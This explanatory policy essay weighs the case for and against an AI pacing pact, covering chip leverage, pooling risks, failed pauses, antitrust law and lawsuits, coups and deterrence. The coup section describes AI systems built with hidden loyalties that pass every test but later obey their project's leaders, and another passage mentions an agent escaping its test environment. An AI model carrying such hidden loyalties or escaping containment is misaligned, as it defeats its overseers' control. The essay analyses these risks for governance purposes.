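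The best reply to the problem of outsiders is that a coalition could penalize them. In the example, a penalty of 4 for leaving would keep five members together, though ten members would need a penalty of 31.5. Carlsmith thinks the main leverage would come from the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. A coalition that included the right countries could refuse chips to anyone who rejected its rules. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A country that restrained only its own companies would have much less leverage and might even increase the risk for the world.

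This leverage weakens as programmers learn to do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the outsider with a tenth might need anything from 17 months to almost four years. Progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on it and had less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for at least a few years, though probably not for decades. The pact's supporters mostly ask for a pause of a year or two, and control of the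 chip supply seems adequate for that, provided that the countries controlling it join the pact.

### Cooperation that speeds up the race

Some forms of cooperation could bring the danger sooner even if everyone joined. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models companies that pool compute, data and discoveries about model design. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they impose on others, which in this model is the time that safety researchers lose.

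Each company owns an AI project whose value *V* grows on average but fluctuates, like a share price. If researchers have *τ* years to work on safety before deployment, the AI is safe with probability *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* measures how fast they learn. An unsafe AI costs every company the same amount, *D*, whoever built it. The company that deploys first pays *I*, and the company that follows still receives a share *S* of the prize.

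Deploying first is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). *D* doesn't appear in this threshold because the shared loss cancels out, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. But deploying is worth the risk only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). If *I* = 10, *S* = 25%, *π* = 50% and *D* = 100, the two thresholds are 40 and 160. At *V* = 100, the leader can expect to lose 22.5 and the follower 37.5, so each company rushes to deploy first although both would do better if neither deployed. Kapelko takes this part of the model from an earlier paper by Tan, who called the range between the thresholds the Suicide Region.

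Now two companies pool their resources, which multiplies the value of both projects by *k*. The thresholds stay where they are, so both companies reach them sooner and safety researchers have less time. A deal that benefits both companies therefore makes a disaster more likely for everyone. Kapelko proposes that a regulator should arrange such deals and charge a fee equal to the expected damage:

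*r* = *λ*e^(−*λτ*) × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ* × *D*.

The first term is the extra risk from losing a year of safety research, the second is the total time the two companies save, and *μ* is the yearly growth rate of a project's value. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, safety researchers would have had five years without the deal, projects grow in value by 50% a year, and the deal makes both projects 5% more valuable. Each company then arrives about five weeks early, for a total of about ten weeks. Losing a full year would add 7.4 percentage points to the risk, so the formula attributes about 1.5 points to the deal and sets the fee at 1.5% of *D*.

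The companies will pay only if their gain exceeds the fee. If their projects are equally valuable, *V* must exceed *λ*e^(−*λτ*)*D*/*μ*, whatever the size of the deal. With the numbers just given, *D* can be at most 6.8 times the value of one project. Kapelko expects large companies to gain far more than any reasonable fee, but their gain could hardly exceed a fee based on a catastrophe that kills most people, so for a danger of that size the formula would in effect ban pooling resources.

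The regulator would spend the fees on alignment research, which would raise *λ* and eventually close the gap between the thresholds. But some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too large a share of the money has this effect, no number of deals can make the safety fund win its race against the companies, because each deal speeds the companies up too much. In a stricter version of the calculation, where safety builds up gradually, very large numbers of deals are counterproductive if any of the money has this effect. Kapelko proposes funding only projects that have little to do with general capability, but researchers have no settled way of identifying them.

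These results are a serious objection to a joint project, or to a safety pool that lets members share compute and model designs. They are a weaker objection to a limit on the pace of development, which does not make anyone's project more valuable, or to joint work on the verification tools that Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe to share.

Inspection can also spread methods. Carlsmith considers an international body that must approve each new step in AI development. An American company would have to show the body how its system works, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff might pass the details to Beijing. A secret Chinese project could then use those details, which would shorten the time the pact could hold. A national regulator avoids most of this difficulty because it can hire people all the companies trust. Inspectors who check only how much compute a company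 uses would also learn less than those who judge whether its model is safe, so a compute limit is easier to run jointly with a rival than a system of approvals.

Even a discovery that helps only with safety could lead a developer to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival will accept larger gambles than humanity should. A developer who would never launch a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone might launch it once a shared technique had cut the chance to 20%, which would raise the actual risk from zero to 20%. This argument applies if the developer's own caution was holding it back. If competition means that someone will launch anyway, the same technique cuts the risk from 50% to 20%.

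### What a failed pause leaves behind

A pact that stops companies from training larger models doesn't necessarily stop them from buying chips. If the compute available to them doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. If the compute needed for a given result also halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in the same time, and a company could train a model as if it had 128 times its original compute. If the pact then collapsed, its members could make that jump almost at once. In an ordinary race they would have built several generations of models along the way and could have noticed faults in each. Bostrom adds that the public would have missed the chance to adapt to the weaker systems. In the worst case, he suggests, a pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous models, when nobody could control them.

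The jump would be smaller if investors expected the pause to last. Companies would then have less reason to buy chips for training runs they couldn't carry out, although they would still need some to serve customers with existing models. If compute doubled only every 18 months and the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months, the combined growth over two years would be about sevenfold. If nobody trusted the pact, companies could stockpile chips for the day it failed, so the pacts most likely to collapse could also be followed by the largest jumps.

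Members could limit chips as well as training runs, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and prefers conditions that apply again at each level of capability. A gradual approach helps if the pact ends as planned, but if it collapsed suddenly, the limits would end all at once.

Still, the companies would also have had all this compute after two years of racing. The accumulated compute makes a failed pause worse than no pause only if a sudden jump adds more danger than two extra years of safety research would remove. That could well happen if researchers used the time badly.

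### False assurance

A pact may also do harm by persuading people that someone has dealt with the problem. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of passing a strict law that would cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 20%. The average risk is then 26%. Now suppose a weak voluntary pact lowers the risk to 29% by itself but makes lawmakers feel less urgency, so the chance of the law falls to 20%. If the law would still remove ten percentage points, the average risk is 27%, which is higher than without the pact even though its members have kept every promise. In this example the pact does harm whenever it pushes the chance of the law below 30%.

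Bostrom describes a related failure in which badly designed rules produce safety theatre, and staff spend time on paperwork when they might have worked on real risks. He also worries that if a pause came too early, people would see no benefit and be less willing to pause later, when it would be useful. Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023 lends this some support.

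A pact could also lead rivals to relax too soon. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. A government that trusted an AI treaty with the same weakness might spend less on watching its rival, leaving itself less time to detect a breakout and respond.

But weak agreements do not always displace strong ones. Amodei and the state lawmakers who wrote to the companies in September support both voluntary coordination and binding law. A pact that requires members to report accidents, or admits evaluators who are free to publish their findings, would also give the public new reasons to worry. False assurance is a bigger danger when a pact produces signatures but little information, as the White House Accord may.

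### The cost of waiting

Even a pact that works perfectly could do harm by delaying advanced AI. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

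He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

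Few proposed pacts would forgo superintelligence forever, so the more relevant question is how long to wait. Suppose launching now carries a risk of disaster *P*, and success would remove a yearly death rate of *m*. Someone who dies while waiting loses a future they would have had only if the launch succeeded, which has probability 1 − *P*. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers *P* by more than *m*(1 − *P*). This simplified rule leaves out the value of the year itself, which is small compared with 1,400 years.

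Bostrom's 40 years correspond to a death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high and uses 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. He uses 0.1% for civilisation as a whole, which is his rough figure for the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war. The table applies the simplified rule to all three rates and shows the fall in risk, in percentage points, that would justify one more year of delay.

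| Present risk of disaster | Bostrom's 2.5% | Carlsmith's 0.75% | Carlsmith's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The lower death rate seems right for a short delay, because only people who die during the delay lose their chance. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is close to Carlsmith's rate. Carlsmith estimates that waiting would be justified if it lowered the risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also gives great weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a short delay.

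Bostrom's results are weaker evidence against a pause than the 97% suggests. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. He usually recommends launching at once when the risk is low. He also sees little point in waiting when safety research is very slow, unless the risk is extreme and there is almost no progress, in which case the best choice is never to launch. A longer wait is better for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, while an earlier launch is better for people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

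Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before developers can build such a system from the time between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build the system, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. For a wide range of risks, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and in many cases to hurry beforehand, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This counts against a pact that slows development now. But a company that has just built the system cannot safely pause for a year if a rival is three months behind, so the plan seems to need a pact, or a very long lead, at the moment when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

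In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom attacks *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's introduction does warn that the analysis leaves out important factors, including how someone who mainly wants to minimise existential risk would judge timing. Most people who support a pact have that aim, so the paper cannot show that they are wrong to support one.

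Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, which is a reason to decide in advance how a pact would end. Carlsmith favours restraint but criticises advocates who would keep it in place until they had something like a formal proof of safety. Once the risk from AI is down to 1% and falling by a twentieth each year, another year of waiting removes only 0.05 percentage points, about half the yearly risk he thinks humanity faces from other catastrophes.

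## The case that a pact would concentrate power

A pact's members would decide how fast one of the world's most valuable technologies develops, and someone would have to judge when the pact should end. Some critics argue that a pact between companies would be a cartel, in which competitors limit competition for their own profit. Others argue that a joint project, or a small club of states, would hold too much power even if its founders meant well. A government could prevent a cartel by running the pact itself, but it would then hold much of the power that worries the second group.

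### Why a slowdown might pay

Suppose three AI companies each take in 40 a year and spend 50, mostly on training better models than the other two, so each loses 10. If all three agree to spend only 30, none falls behind, customers have no better model to switch to, and each company makes a profit of 10. Each is then 20 a year better off, whether or not any of them does extra safety research.

The American Conservative suggests that saving money is the real attraction of pacing. OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, and Musk's AI company also loses money. A pact could remove this motive by requiring members to put their savings into safety research. Each company in the example would still lose 10, so willingness to accept such a clause would be a fair test of good faith.

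The magazine also compares outside evaluators with the published freight rates that American railway cartels once lobbied for. Publishing the rates protected the cartels by preventing members from offering customers secret discounts. The comparison identifies a real difficulty, because inspection makes an agreement between competitors more stable whether the agreement protects the public or the members' profits. But Anthropic's evaluators check Anthropic's own safety commitments. They would serve the same purpose as the published rates only if the AI companies agreed on a pace of development and the evaluators policed it.

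The magazine also complains that only rich companies could afford the new rules. It cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Great Depression that trade associations keep prices high. His plan covered firms with at least 50 employees. A rule that applied only to frontier companies would spare small firms most of the cost, but a newcomer would become subject to it just as it began to threaten the leaders. The rule would therefore protect the leaders' position more than it would keep newcomers out of the AI business.

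### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Steelmakers who agreed to produce less steel, for example, couldn't defend the agreement by showing that the country had too much of it.

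In a coordinated pause, competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products for a time. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a pause may be both the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and the one most likely to break competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that an agreement's wording and structure matter. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

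Even the rule of reason may not help. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so defendants cannot argue that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

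The companies' legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but high if they all sign a contract to stop. Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor more defensible, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

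Companies that want an effective pause will write down what triggers it, how members check one another and what happens to a member that breaks the agreement. Those terms also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The simplest way to stay within the law is therefore to keep promises vague and voluntary, but that makes them easier to break.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that the Act ensures courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures and limits damages to the actual loss. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their loss, so companies that cost their customers $100 million would owe $100 million under the Act instead of $300 million. The Act covers theoretical work, experiments,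 prototype testing and the exchange of research results, all of which pooled safety research might involve. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

A joint project could fall on either side of that line, because its research might qualify but its members would also stop building competing systems. OpenAI's charter raises a smaller version of this problem. It promises that if a careful, well-intentioned rival comes close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. Felstead thinks stopping alone could count as OpenAI's own decision, but helping would presumably require the rival's consent and so create an agreement.

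Sharing incident reports carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing AI threats and vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates. A report that an agent escaped its test environment should raise few antitrust concerns if it leaves out when the company plans to sell the model.

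### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

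The plaintiffs allege an agreement in which Amodei's essay was the offer and the messages of support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day were a public acceptance, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they also trace the alleged coordination back to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July.

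The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a line quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer says it could kill everyone if private agreements between the companies control safety. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Some supporters of pacing agree with them that a law would be better than a private deal.

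The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. A message such as Musk's "Dario is right" sets no speed, date or penalty. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that pauses on its own initiative has not made an agreement. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar case in which consumers said that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would likewise need evidence that they would have had a better chatbot without the agreement.

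The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge had refused the separation by 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

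Four non-profit groups have meanwhile sued the same companies, and Meta, for developing AI too fast. On 12 November they asked a California state court to stop the companies from developing and deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on a state law against unfair competition. If they won, the companies would have to stop even without a pact, and complying with the court order would not be a conspiracy.

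### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain kinds of safety conversations, which officials would not need to attend. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

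Both companies may be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests. His firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful, but sees the rule of reason as a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. OpenAI can therefore talk about safety without a waiver, but Amodei would probably need one to set a common limit on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October some companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

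Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption together were asking for barriers against new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any frontier company that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

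Other critics attack the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies with common commercial interests write the rules behind a waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but a customer or a new company could make the same objection.

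The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a forum of competition experts published on 17 November, shows little support for an antitrust exemption. Most contributors preferred guidance from the agencies, perhaps in a letter stating how the Justice Department views a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another warned that if officials could trade competition for safety, they would soon trade it for other social goals. A third would have the government regulate AI directly rather than rely on agreements among companies.

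Federal guidance would probably be enough to protect incident reports and joint testing, but a limit on the pace of AI development would need more. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the companies no immunity.

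Felstead's proposals would go further. Congress could amend the research Act to allow limits on output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the limits are public, temporary and open to review. It could also extend to AI a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. His cleanest solution is a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, because companies would then be complying with the law and not conspiring with each other.

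An amendment limited to named dangers seems better than a general waiver. Companies would have to point to a test result before they slowed down, and could not justify cutting costs by citing safety in general. But if AI research is accelerating faster than people can follow, some of the danger comes from that speed, which may not show up in any single test result. A rule tied to specific findings could then stop companies from slowing down when they need to.

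### One project or several

Congress could make a pact legal, but that would not make a monopoly over advanced AI any safer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why such a monopoly could threaten even an established democracy. Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this protection.

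They describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace people in the army and government with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could give their systems hidden loyalties, so that military robots pass every test but later obey those leaders. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could resist.

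A joint project would make all three easier in some respects. Its leaders would have the only system of its kind, so nobody outside the project could use an equally capable one to look for hidden loyalties or defend against an attack. A flaw planted in the project's model could also reach the army, police and ministries at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that projects share their most capable systems with several bodies.

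More projects also mean more people who might attempt a coup. In a made-up example, the leaders of any project have a 2% chance of trying to seize power. With one project and no comparable system to oppose it, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall risk is 1.6%. With five projects, the chance of an attempt rises to about 10%, but if rivals stop nine out of ten attempts, the overall risk is about 1%. If the rivals were weaker and more than 16% of attempts succeeded, the single project would be safer. The case for several projects therefore depends on their staying similarly capable.

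An unrestrained race may not keep the companies level. If AI speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead could leave the others far behind, reducing five competitive projects to one. A pacing pact that limited the leader most would help preserve the balance. If checkpoints freeze the companies' ranking, as Sinha objects, they at least prevent one company from pulling far ahead. The argument about coups is therefore mainly an objection to joint projects, and could even support pacing.

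Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single Western project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between states. It might keep its secrets better with government help, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies, so the overall effects on racing and security are uncertain. It seems clearer that a single project would concentrate power, because it would remove the competitors that now limit one another's influence and give customers a choice. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good, and says the question needs more research.

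Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger might reject that conclusion. If merging cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 10% but raised the risk of a seizure of power from 2% to 6%, it would still reduce the overall danger, at least for anyone who considers the two outcomes equally bad. Forethought doubts such figures because much of the race is with China and would continue after a Western merger.

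### Dividing control

Supporters of a joint project can reply that members of a single organisation can share control of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a global system of communications satellites. The American member began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions generally needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% of the votes. The United States could therefore block such a decision, but it needed about a third of the other countries' votes to pass one. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's voting share at 40%.

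Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes give up sole control of a valuable technology in return for its partners' money and markets. It is weaker evidence that votes would restrain whoever physically held an advanced AI system. A member that ignored a vote about satellites would still have needed its partners' ground stations to reach customers in their countries. But a government hosting a joint AI project could seize the data centres, and might not need anyone else's cooperation to use them.

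Members would therefore have to divide control of the AI itself as well as the votes. They could place data centres in several countries, require keys from several governments to run the most capable model, and let each member's experts inspect it for hidden loyalties. These arrangements would slow the project and give each key-holder a veto that it could use to bargain over unrelated issues. They would also fail if the key-holders conspired.

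Dividing power among a pact's members gives outsiders no share of it. Chinese state media objected to Amodei's plan partly for this reason, and China Daily called it a club with rules "drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders can also set up a rival, as the Soviet Union did in 1971 when it founded Intersputnik instead of joining the satellite organisation Intelsat. Intersputnik did little harm, but a rival AI project would restart the race.

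The two objections apply differently to the five kinds of pact. The entries in the middle column of the table hold if American companies make the pact among themselves, without a law that requires or permits it.

| Kind of pact | Risk under antitrust law | Power given to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Low, if members leave out release plans | Little |
| Common standards with inspection | Moderate, and higher if the standard delays releases or excludes rivals | Some, for whoever writes the standard |
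| Pacing | High | Some, for whoever sets the limit |
| Verified halt | High | Some, for whoever can lift it |
| Joint project | Uncertain for shared research, high for ending separate development | Most, unless members divide control |

A treaty backed by national law would remove most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying their governments. It would not reduce the power described in the table's right-hand column, and could increase it by letting officials decide which companies may advance. Officials enforcing a halt would at least have no new system to misuse, but the managers of a joint project would be building one.

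## The case for keeping a lead or deterring rivals instead

Someone who rejects a pact with China still has to decide what to do about Chinese AI. Suppose the US government has strong evidence that a Chinese project will be able to deploy a system of decisive power within two years. Washington can accept this, negotiate terms, or use threats and sabotage to prevent it. The Chinese government would have the same options if an American company were close to deploying such a system.

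Accepting a rival's success avoids a war but leaves the rival to decide how careful to be and what to use the system for. An agreement would therefore have to cover the system's uses as well as its safety tests, because proof that an American system reliably obeyed American generals would do little to reassure Beijing. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

A country can coerce a rival without anyone's consent. Other countries have tried most forms of coercion against Iran's nuclear programme, including financial sanctions, air strikes and Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges. The sanctions helped bring about an agreement in 2015, while the worm only delayed the programme.

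Opponents of a pact with China mostly favour one of two strategies. The United States and its allies could try to stay so far ahead that they never have to decide whether to make a pact, or states could threaten sabotage so credibly that none tries to dominate the others.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer a few weeks ahead of a careless rival has little time for extra tests, but one that is two years ahead could pause for a year and still finish first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety also rises in proportion to its lead. If the leader is careful, a wide lead could therefore provide much of the safety benefit of a pact without requiring anyone to trust an adversary.

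In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for winning the race. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes both keeping a lead over China and setting rules for those in the lead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the cooperation it proposes as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies, which would use supply chains and export controls to isolate themselves from autocracies. Ryan (2026) explains in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that in a country that adopted the plan, third parties would test powerful models above a compute threshold. The government could block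 or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

The members of such an alliance restrain one another while racing China. They need a pact among themselves because no single company can use the full national lead to slow down. If OpenAI were a year ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only a month ahead of Anthropic, it could wait only a month before Anthropic caught up, unless Anthropic also agreed to wait. The argument for keeping a lead is therefore an objection to a pact with China but a reason for one among American companies.

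Export controls could give the alliance more time. If they slowed Chinese progress by a third, the members could slow down by a third without losing their lead, as long as the controls worked. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The evidence on how well the controls work is mixed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance in some respects at lower cost, Amodei concluded that the controls mattered even more than before. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, reply that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to use them more efficiently. They accept that the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up, but think the controls only delay the arrival of very powerful AI in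 China. The lead strategy can work with a delay, provided the alliance uses the time for safety. A lead lets companies slow down, but they could just as easily use it to win customers.

The leader could also lose its advantage through theft. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scale of five security levels and puts the AI companies at level two or three. Only level five withstands a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model's weights and had the skill to use and improve the model could erase most of the gap overnight, although a shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run.

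Even a leader that kept its secrets and built a safe system would have to stop a careless follower from building a dangerous one a year later. The strategy of keeping a lead therefore assumes that the winner gains something close to a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would be enough. If capabilities rise in many small steps, a developer at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. They add that military strength may depend largely on mass-producing weapons, which better software might not speed up much in the short term.

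### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a great power losing such a race would disable its rival's AI project rather than accept domination. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as the last resort. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

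For MAIM to work, a state must be able to see what its rivals are building and damage their projects, and all sides need a rough idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think AI projects are vulnerable enough now. Data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Supporters of the lead strategy want American companies to tighten security, which is nearly the opposite advice.

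Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at AI research that runs without human involvement, which they consider the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible way to lose control. They don't think the threshold has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems keen to find out how destructive it would have to be. But American companies may well reach the threshold first. The US government would then have to tolerate China's ability to wreck American data centres, which few presidents would find easy to defend.

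Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or the project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose that a project is worth 100 to a state, and that a successful attack would end the project and also do 50 worth of damage to other businesses. If the attack succeeds with probability *q* and does no harm when it fails, continuing is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q*. Stopping is worth zero, so the state does better by continuing unless *q* exceeds about 67%. But if the state could switch to a slower method, with people supervising the research, that is worth 60 and that nobody would attack, it should do so once *q* exceeds about 27%. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that threats against especially risky methods could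 change how a determined state builds AI, even if they could not make it stop.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar point about costs and argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to attack earlier and on weaker evidence, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

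Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that the race would make governments fear being overtaken even without MAIM, but a government that had spent years preparing to sabotage foreign data centres would find it easier to act on that fear in a crisis.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, partly because they doubt that a victim could reliably identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling projects in advance, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible. That is true of the sabotage itself, but the victim might still retaliate against the wrong country.

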